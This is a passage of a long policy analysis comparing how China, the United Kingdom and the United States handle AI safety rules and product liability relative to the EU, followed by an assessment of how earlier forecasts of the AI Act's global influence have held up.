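The case that the United States will diverge from the EU is strongest at the federal level. Congress has passed neither an equivalent of the AI Act nor a product liability rule for AI. Even the most ambitious bills differ from EU law, either by requiring approval before release or by compensating third parties but not users. The White House treats European digital regulation as a trade barrier, and because it opposes the AI Act, the president is unlikely to sign a similar bill.

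The states and courts are reaching rules similar to the EU's by a separate route. California requires the most important AI companies to publish risk frameworks and report incidents. In its courts, an injured user can sue under strict liability, get access to documents and sometimes have the burden of proof reversed. Most of this law is older than the 2024 Directive or comes from American sources. The prediction that any strict liability for AI in California would rest on domestic precedents has held so far.

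Leaving the question to the courts makes the law less certain for injured people. A user in Lyon can read in a statute that software is a product, while a user in Fresno would have to win that point in court, and someone in another state might lose it. Case law could also change faster than European law, since one appeals court ruling on a chatbot would immediately bind the courts beneath it.

Clear evidence of copying from the EU would be a provision that American law has no reason to contain, such as a presumption of defect when technical complexity makes proof "excessively difficult". The AI LEAD Act leaves the burden of proof on the claimant, and the SAFE draft's sponsors have not announced any similar provision.

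## China and the United Kingdom: AI rules in the other host jurisdictions

China and the United Kingdom also host frontier developers. No treaty has ever obliged China to follow EU law, and Chinese legislators have borrowed the parts that suited them, especially on privacy. The United Kingdom was a member state when the EU passed the 1985 Directive, so it had to write the Directive into its own law. Now that it has left, it must decide whether to follow when the EU changes its rules.

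### China's rules, one technology at a time

China has no general AI statute. Its binding AI rules come mostly from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices online content. Each rule covers one kind of service.

The rule on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and applies to software that fills a news feed, ranks search results or assigns orders to delivery riders. Platforms must let users switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, and must protect riders' pay and rest when an algorithm assigns work. A service that can influence public opinion must also file details of its algorithm with the agency.

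A rule on "deep synthesis" followed in January 2023, covering text, images, voices and video made or altered with AI. Providers must verify users' identities and label content that could mislead the public.

After ChatGPT's release, the agency turned to generative AI. Its draft of April 2023 would have required everything a model produced to be true and accurate, which no developer could have promised. The final measures, in force since August 2023, require providers only to take effective steps to improve accuracy. They keep the ban on content that threatens state power or national unity, and they require a security assessment before the launch of a public chatbot that can influence opinion. They exempt companies that do not offer the service to the public in China, so a Chinese developer could sell a model only abroad without following them. This weakens the idea that a host country's rules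 protect users everywhere.

### Where the Chinese rules came from

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, followed the ideas behind the rules back through Chinese newspapers, academic papers and company reports. The algorithm rule began with the Communist Party's worry that apps such as the news service Toutiao had replaced editors in deciding what people read. The protections for delivery riders owe a lot to a 2020 magazine investigation that described how the riders' platforms kept shortening delivery times.

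Two Chinese provisions that resemble EU rules are unlikely to have come from the EU, because China adopted them first. China's E-Commerce Law of 2018 required online shops to offer search results not tailored to a customer's personal traits, four years before the EU adopted a similar duty for the largest platforms. China has required labels on audio and video made with deep learning since January 2020, more than a year before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

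China's AI rules drew indirectly on European ideas. The algorithm rule is based partly on the country's 2021 privacy law, which took its safeguards for people subject to automated decisions from the GDPR.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks China's AI rules look harsher than they are. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that officials are strict about political content but otherwise lenient, because the state wants the industry to grow. The softening of the draft generative AI rules fits her account.

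### The general AI law

In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would send the legislature a draft AI law, and it repeated the plan in 2024. In its 2025 plan, it listed no such draft and promised only to advance legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI. That October the legislature instead added an article on AI, in force since January 2026, to the Cybersecurity Law. The article commits the state to support research and improve risk monitoring, but it does not give injured people a new legal claim.

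Scholars had also written drafts of their own. A group led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law in August 2023. A company would have needed a licence to develop or provide any AI on a "negative list" of risky kinds, and would have had to compensate anyone harmed by that AI unless the company could prove it was not at fault. Claimants would have found it easier to win compensation than under ordinary negligence, but harder than under the 2024 Directive. In March 2024 a second group, including Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published a draft with extra duties for "critical" AI and a chapter on liability.

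The two drafts resemble the AI Act, whose text was public by then, in sorting AI by risk and putting the heaviest duties on the top tier. But China already used negative lists to decide which industries were closed to investors, and its privacy law already made companies prove that they were not at fault. At most, the drafts copied a principle from the AI Act and put it in Chinese legal terms. Neither draft has any official standing.

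### Who pays when AI causes harm in China

Claims over AI therefore fall under general law. The Civil Code, in force since 2021, makes producers liable for harm caused by defective products without proof of carelessness. The Product Quality Law of 1993, which followed the European model, defines a product as something processed or manufactured for sale. Neither mentions software. Under the Code, if a defect comes to light after a sale, a producer that fails to warn customers or recall the product owes compensation for the additional harm. Punitive damages are possible if the producer knew of the defect and someone died or suffered serious injury.

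The Hangzhou Internet Court issued the clearest ruling on chatbots in December 2025. A man had asked a chatbot about a university and received wrong information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot generated an offer to pay him 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong. He sued the provider for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that the offer did not bind the company, and that he had to prove fault because generative AI was a service, not a product. It reasoned that a chatbot has no fixed use against which to test its quality, that wrong text is not usually dangerous, that providers cannot fully foresee or control the output, and that strict liability might hold back innovation. The court found the company not at fault because it had warned users about errors and taken reasonable technical steps.

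The plaintiff in the Hangzhou case would have lost under the EU's 2024 Directive too, because bad information is not a product and he had suffered no injury. The court's reasoning matters more than the result because it excluded software supplied as a service from strict liability, partly for the sake of the industry, whereas the EU included it. The decision does not bind other Chinese courts, although the Supreme People's Court could settle the point nationally through a judicial interpretation.

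Suppose the insulin app injures a woman in Chengdu. If the judge follows the Hangzhou court, she must show that the developer was careless. She has an easier claim if regulators have registered the app as a medical device, because the Civil Code lets patients claim for defective devices without proving fault. If the app is a chatbot that people happen to ask about insulin, she probably cannot make that claim.

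Claimants have done better when AI copied something that belonged to them. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded 250,000 yuan to a voice actor after a company used her recordings to build an AI voice without her consent. The court held that the Civil Code's protection of a person's voice extends to an AI voice that people can recognise as theirs. That October, an appeal court awarded the Brazilian voice actor much less.

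In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court used safety rules to decide a liability claim against a website whose image generator had produced pictures of the Japanese character Ultraman. The court found the site careless partly because it lacked a complaints channel, warnings to users and labels, all of which Chinese AI rules require. It awarded 10,000 yuan. The effect resembles that of the 2024 Directive's presumption for products that break safety rules, but the court applied ordinary negligence law.

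A 2022 Shenzhen regulation requires the owner or manager of a driverless car to compensate the victim of a crash for which the car is responsible. The owner or manager can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. Vietnam has since chosen a similar order of payment for high-risk AI.

### The law Britain inherited

Britain put the 1985 Directive into law through Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Law Commission, an independent law-reform body for England and Wales, had proposed strict liability for manufacturers ten years earlier, but Parliament acted only when the Directive required it. The Act gave manufacturers a slightly more generous development-risk defence than the Directive did. The European Commission took Britain to the EU's Court of Justice over the wording and lost in 1997.

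The 2024 Directive does not bind Great Britain, which left the EU before the Directive passed. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 reformed product safety law but, as Baker McKenzie notes, did not change the strict liability regime. The Act allows ministers to accept products that meet EU safety requirements, so Britain can follow the EU on product safety by regulation, but matching the Directive would take an Act of Parliament.

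A woman in Liverpool injured by the insulin app is therefore in much the same position as the man in Osaka. She downloaded it, and it is unclear whether a download is a "product" under the 1987 Act. If it is not, she has to prove negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, has consulted on a legal statement about AI harms. Like Japan's guideline, such a statement cannot change the law. According to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*, the draft covers how far the 1987 Act applies and the law of negligent misstatement and defamation for chatbots that give false information.

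### What the Law Commission proposes

The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describes the 1987 regime as "no longer fit for purpose". The review covers the definitions of product, defect, producer and damage, the ten-year limit on claims, and whether AI's opacity makes the burden of proof too heavy. The Law Commission must also consider how to promote innovation and the adoption of new technology. Freshfields' *New terms of reference for UK product liability reform project* notes "unmistakeable echoes" of the 2024 Directive.

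The echoes became louder on 8 October 2026, when the Law Commission published its provisional proposals.

| Issue | 2024 Directive | Law Commission's provisional proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Software and AI | Products, however supplied | Products, however supplied, along with design features of social media and other platforms |
| Who can be liable besides the maker | Importers, authorised representatives, fulfilment service providers and some platforms | Adds UK authorised representatives, fulfilment service providers and online marketplaces |
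| Help with proof | Presumptions of defect and causation, and a duty to disclose evidence | A presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" where proof is exceptionally difficult |
| Loss of data | Covered, except data used professionally | Covered |
| Limit on claims | Ten years, restarting after a substantial modification, or 25 years for latent injuries | Ten years, restarting after a substantial modification by a producer, or 25 years for latent harm |

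The 25-year limit is the best evidence of copying. The 1987 Act has a flat ten-year limit, and the EU reached 25 only after negotiation, since the European Commission had proposed 15. A British body starting from its own law would have been unlikely to choose the same number. The list of newly liable firms also suggests copying.

Other parts do not come from the EU. Listing the design features of social media is closer to the approach of the American judge who examined apps feature by feature, and the risk-sharing mechanism has no equivalent in the Directive. The Law Commission had less need for the Directive's disclosure duty, because English courts already order each side to hand over relevant documents. On the four-outcome scale, a statute along these lines would count as a copied principle with some copied text.

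Consultees have until 14 January 2027 to respond, so their views on matching the EU are not yet public. CMS's *Product Liability Reform in the UK* says that matching the EU would create one set of rules across the UK and reduce trade frictions, but would probably increase claims, insurance costs and prices. It suggests that the government could wait to see how the Directive works in practice during 2027. Waiting would be learning in the strict sense, but the Law Commission expects to publish its final report late in 2027, probably too early for European judgments to inform it. The Law Commission's proposals rest on the Directive's text and the known weaknesses of the 1987 Act.

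The government then has to accept the recommendations and find time in Parliament, so a new Act before 2029 would be quick. The Law Commission's 1977 report shows the risk of delay, since Parliament did not legislate until an EU deadline required it to, and Great Britain now has no such deadline.

### Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland still follows a list of EU laws on goods, including the 1985 Product Liability Directive, under the Windsor Framework, the UK-EU arrangement that avoids a hard border on the island of Ireland. When the EU replaces a listed law, the new version applies in Northern Ireland unless the "Stormont Brake" stops it. To use the brake, 30 members of the Northern Ireland Assembly from at least two parties must ask the UK government to notify the EU within two months.

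The Windsor Framework Democratic Scrutiny Committee's *Inquiry into Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), whose public survey drew no responses, found that the new law differed significantly from the old one but would not have the lasting harmful effect on daily life that the Stormont Brake requires. The 2024 Directive therefore applies in Northern Ireland, and CMS expects the UK government to transpose it by statutory instrument. The deadline is 9 December 2026. If ministers miss it, a claimant in Belfast will face the same gap as one in a member state that transposes late.

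Once the instrument is in force, a woman in Belfast injured by the insulin app will have the presumptions and the clear claim that the woman in Liverpool lacks. The government has noticed the problem and, in a December 2024 memorandum that CMS quotes, promised to consider updating product liability "on a UK-wide basis".

The AI Act has reached Northern Ireland through a treaty rather than by diffusion, as with Norway's adoption through the EEA. The UK and the EU adopted a decision on artificial intelligence on 10 November 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Joint Statement on the Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee, 10 November 2026* (2026), and Decision No 3/2026 added a newly adopted EU act to the Framework's list. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan had told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence: Northern Ireland* (2025), that the proposal was to apply the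 AI Act "to a limited extent". Barry Scannell, an Irish lawyer quoted in Irish Legal News' *AI businesses in Northern Ireland facing tougher regulation than rest of UK*, called the addition arguably more symbolic than necessary, because companies selling AI in the EU must follow the Act anyway.

### The AI bill and the Manchester Compact

The United Kingdom has no general AI law. Since a 2023 white paper, governments have relied on existing regulators to apply a few shared principles. Developers voluntarily let the AI Security Institute, a government body, test their models. In July 2024 a new Labour government promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it did not introduce a bill.

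Parliament has pressed for one. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) found the existing law "patchy and confused", with no single body to coordinate it. The committee objected that developers can use contracts to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to find or prevent the danger. A clinic that licenses the insulin app, for example, may have agreed to bear the cost of its errors. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers and a ban on AI that infers emotions. The EU AI Act bans emotion inference only at work and in education.

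The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that a domestic AI bill should come after international principles, as Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). On 30 November 2026 he called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026). Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

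Britain is trying to start its own multilateral route for diffusion. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so an agreement would reach nearly every host jurisdiction. But with such a broad membership, the G20 may accept only general principles that each member could claim to follow already. The announced topics resemble the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice more than liability law, and they do not include compensation. Britain's record may also be awkward, since it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration of February 2025.

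### Liability ahead of safety

Britain is the clearest exception so far to the expectation that safety rules spread more easily than liability rules. The Law Commission has published liability proposals similar to the 2024 Directive, while the government has postponed its AI bill. Britain also hosts Google DeepMind, and host jurisdictions are expected to be slow to make developers liable.

The history of the 1987 Act explains much of this. A country that already has the 1985 text can update it more easily than build a regulator, and law reform of this kind attracts little attention. Swiss officials copied EU law most freely on subjects that few voters noticed. The cost also wouldn't fall mainly on British companies, because most of the AI used in Britain is American. The prediction could still be right if ministers shelve the Law Commission's report or Google and others lobby against it.

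The UK government may go beyond the Directive. In October's budget it promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, building on the Law Commission's work (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). A hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. The 2024 Directive gives companies no claim, so if ministers want software makers to pay for losses like these, they will need a different model or one of their own.

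China fits the earlier predictions better. It hosts many frontier developers, and no legislature there has extended strict liability to AI in general. The Hangzhou court also declined to do so, citing the industry's growth as one reason. Trade with Europe gives China little reason to change this. A run of successful claims under the Directive could persuade British ministers to act on the Law Commission's report, but change in China is more likely to follow a serious accident at home, like those that led South Korea to act on chemicals.

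## Earlier forecasts and how they have fared

Researchers began predicting how far the EU's AI rules would spread before the EU had finished writing them. Siegmann and Anderljung published a long, detailed forecast in August 2022, based on the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. Two months earlier, Alex Engler had published a more cautious forecast in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. Both forecasts used words such as "likely" to express confidence and set no deadlines, so scoring them takes some judgment.

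### Siegmann and Anderljung, claim by claim

| Forecast from 2022 | Score in December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large US companies will apply the high-risk rules outside the EU | Not yet testable | The EU has postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| China is likelier than the US to copy EU AI rules | Not borne out | China has no general AI law, and the likeliest borrower in either country is Colorado |
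| The US will not pass stricter legislation than the EU | Borne out | Congress has passed no general AI law |
| Countries that trade heavily with the EU are especially likely to copy it | Not borne out | Switzerland declined, and Britain has no AI bill |
| Other countries will take up the risk-based approach | Borne out in part | Vietnam and Kazakhstan have risk tiers, but most countries do not |
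| Other countries will copy EU liability law for AI | Not yet testable | The 2024 Directive is only now taking effect |

The forecast about American companies matters most for people outside Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung expected it to hold for medical devices and perhaps for software used to hire and manage workers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* (2026), the regulation that postponed the high-risk duties took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to start.

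The reasoning behind the forecast still looks sound for some duties. A study for the Commission estimated that a new quality management system would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to run. Most of that cost doesn't depend on how many countries the company serves, so running the system only for Europe would save little. The data rules might instead push companies towards a separate European model, because the draft required training data that suited the place where the system would be used.

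American courts could also push companies toward or away from selling the same product in both markets. If a company finds a fault in its European product, an American court may conclude that it should have known about the same fault in its American one. The company could respond by fixing the fault everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung speculated that it might instead keep the two products separate, so that a fault in one would not be evidence of a fault in the other.

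Siegmann and Anderljung also pointed out early that lawmakers might add special duties for general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 draft lacked. Lawmakers later did so. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Bridging the Atlantic* notes that the Commission's new enforcement powers include restricting or recalling a model, and that companies building on a model can complain about its developer.

There is little sign so far that these duties have changed what developers tell users. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found only "faint traces" of the AI Act in developers' privacy documents, and Mistral was the only developer to cite it. The study appeared three months after the duties began, and privacy policies are an unlikely place to find the Act's effects because it mostly requires developers to inform regulators and business customers.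 But the same policies use the GDPR's terms, which suggests the method can detect European influence.

### China, the United States and liability

Siegmann and Anderljung expected China to borrow from the EU because it had done so before, in areas such as competition law, toy safety and the labelling of genetically modified food. They also warned that China had started writing its own AI rules and might need a European model less. So far, the warning has proved more accurate than the forecast. China could still pass a law modelled partly on the AI Act, and one outcome per country is weak evidence about which country was more likely to copy.

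Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that strict rules would reach the US Congress through the states. Companies would oppose a strict state law, but once it passed they would want the same rule nationwide. Something like this has happened, since Anthropic's draft federal bill reuses the thresholds in California's SB 53. But the prediction was about state laws that resembled the EU's, and SB 53 has mostly American origins.

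They wrote in one place that the United States was unlikely to pass stricter legislation, which is correct so far, and in another that it would most likely not adopt stricter regulations. The second forecast has been harder to defend since June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The AI Act, by comparison, does not require a developer to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model.

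Some earlier forecasters thought a "Washington Effect", the spread of American rules abroad, was unlikely because they expected American rules to be laxer. They did not consider that the United States might push other governments to loosen their own rules. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* describes a "Washington Pull" on the EU. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told European officials that their plan to pause parts of the AI Act did not go far enough, and he made relief from steel and aluminium tariffs depend on further digital reforms. But the Commission had also taken office promising competitiveness and simpler rules, as CEPA's *The Washington Effect* notes, so it is hard to say how much of the delay Washington caused.

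The forecast about trading partners has done badly. Switzerland does more than half its goods trade with the EU and declined to copy the Act, while Vietnam and Kazakhstan, which sell little AI to Europe, adopted risk tiers. Siegmann and Anderljung also thought the Act's most important export might be its conformity assessments, the checks that a high-risk system must pass before sale, but foreign legislators have mostly left those out. They expected Brazil to leave AI to existing regulators, as a bill in the lower house then proposed, but the Senate passed a text with European risk categories, which the lower house is now considering.

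Siegmann and Anderljung's liability forecast was tentative, and they made it before the Commission had proposed any rules. They knew that the Commission might update the 1985 Directive or make claims under national law easier, and a month later it proposed to do both. The forecast could still come true for the 2024 Directive, and the Law Commission's proposals in Britain and Japan's review are early signs in its favour. It can no longer come true for the AI Liability Directive, because the Commission withdrew that proposal before it became law. Siegmann and Anderljung declined to predict whether companies would change their products worldwide because of EU liability law. That still seems right, since nobody has measured such a change even for the 1985 Directive.

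### Engler's limited effect

Engler expected manufacturers to follow, worldwide, the EU's rules for AI in regulated products, because running two production lines costs more than running one. Nobody can check this prediction until August 2028. He also predicted that foreign companies and governments would help shape the rules, mainly through standards bodies and a transatlantic trade council. Foreign governments did influence the rules, but he did not foresee that the United States would use tariffs to do so.

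For AI that makes decisions about people, Engler distinguished between connected platforms and local software. LinkedIn trains its job-matching systems on data from its whole network, so a change made for Europe would affect everyone. A firm that builds a separate hiring model for each client could follow the Act only for European clients. Engler thought such a firm might keep performance logs for all its models, since logging is cheap once built, but spend less on human oversight outside the EU. Researchers could test this after December 2027 by comparing one vendor's services in different countries.

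His boldest prediction was that chatbots on most websites would tell visitors everywhere that they were talking to an AI, because adding the notice is trivial. He cited the GDPR as a precedent, writing that many of the world's websites began asking all visitors for consent after it. He was less sure about phone apps, which companies often publish country by country.

More recent evidence makes that precedent look weaker. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) found that 28% of 525 widely visited sites showed cookie banners in every country studied. Many of the others showed them mainly in the EU or not at all. Visits from Germany or Spain also led to about half as many tracker connections as visits from outside the EU. A company that shows consent banners only to Europeans can do the same with chatbot notices. Siegmann and Anderljung were more doubtful than Engler for this reason.

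The prediction is also hard to score. The notices may yet appear everywhere, but that would not show that the EU caused them, because California and China have their own disclosure rules. Engler's overall view, that the Act might only moderately shape regulation abroad, has held up well.

### Almada's comparison with the GDPR

Almada predicted in March 2025 that the AI Act would influence other countries less than the GDPR had, because it faced more competition as a model, and that more approaches to AI regulation would appear. Both predictions have held so far. Siegmann and Anderljung cite Greenleaf's count for two of the GDPR's early years, 2019 and 2020, when 13 countries passed their first data privacy laws and 13 others updated theirs, almost all under the GDPR's influence. More than two years after the AI Act entered into force, few foreign laws resemble it. The comparison favours the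 GDPR, though, because it replaced a 1995 law that many countries had already copied.

Some of Almada's reasons have held up less well. He and Anca Radu doubted that the Act would be the strictest law available, but most countries that have legislated since have passed less strict laws. Almada also thought a lack of expertise would stop some countries from copying the Act. It has not stopped Vietnam or Kazakhstan from adopting similar categories, although it may affect how well they enforce their rules.

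He also warned that similar definitions don't prove one law copied another. The AI Act's definition of an AI system draws on the OECD's, so another law with a similar definition may have taken it from the OECD as well.

Crum's prediction that governments would borrow from one another fits South Korea's law well. It fits the EU's own amendments less well, because they seem to respond more to costs at home and pressure from Washington than to evidence about how foreign AI laws work.

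### Fading or reviving

In January 2025 the Centre for European Reform argued that the Brussels Effect would fade in technology only if the EU passed poor laws, because Europe was still the world's largest importer of digital services. The EU has weakened its position by postponing the rules, but it is less clear whether poor drafting was the main reason for the delay, given Lutnick's demands.

Later in 2025 Anda Bologa of CEPA judged that the Act was inspiring few other countries. She listed Canada among the closest followers although its bill had already lapsed, and she wrote before Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed their laws. She also forecast that a scandal, such as a death caused by a driverless car, could lead governments to adopt the EU's text as a ready-made answer. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 caused a scandal in the United States, but members of Congress turned to American models.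 Her forecast might prove more accurate in a country with no rules of its own to build on.

In 2026 an opinion writer in The Brussels Times suggested that the Act could be on course to become the global default, based on Thomson Reuters Foundation data on companies that cite it. After the article appeared, the EU postponed the high-risk duties that were due to start that August.

### Errors the forecasts share

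Several forecasters treated the EU's text as fixed. Siegmann and Anderljung said they mostly ignored proposed amendments, and Engler considered the draft "sufficiently settled" to analyse. His three categories therefore left out general-purpose models, now the part of the Act that matters most to frontier developers. The timetable for the high-risk rules also changed quickly. Fazlioglu (2026) notes in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that Parliament and the Council agreed on the Omnibus less than six months after the Commission proposed it. The Act's structure and risk-based approach survived, so a country that copies it today will copy much of the design these forecasters analysed.

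Forecasters also relied on what companies say. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a survey in which 68% of American companies expected to spend between $1 million and $10 million on complying with the GDPR. That shows how many companies the law reached, but they could have spent all of that money on protecting Europeans. Siegmann and Anderljung also cite a student thesis, which found that 58% of popular websites offered Americans the rights to delete their data and take it elsewhere. Frankenreiter checked privacy policies by hand and found very few American sites that met most of the GDPR's requirements in their treatment of Americans. The two studies used different samples and measures, but the gap between their results is wide enough to warrant caution about relying on a single figure. Public statements are even weaker evidence. After the GDPR took effect, the heads of Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft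 called for a similar American law, but Congress has not passed one.

The forecasts and later assessments rarely allowed for how slowly liability law spreads. Siegmann and Anderljung note in their appendix that countries in Asia and the Pacific took 7 to 15 years to copy the 1985 Directive, but they give no time frame for their own forecast. Anyone who had judged the 1985 Directive within two years, as commentators have judged the AI Act, would have missed nearly all of its influence abroad.

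The delay also varies. South Korea passed its AI law less than five months after the AI Act entered into force, and the Law Commission took less than two years to publish proposals that echo the 2024 Directive. Updating an existing law may take less time than passing the first law on a subject.

A forecast about liability that gives no date cannot be proved wrong for many years. A better one would specify a year, a number of countries and the provisions that count as copying. An example could be that by the end of 2031 at least three countries outside the European Economic Area will have passed laws that treat software as a product and let courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.
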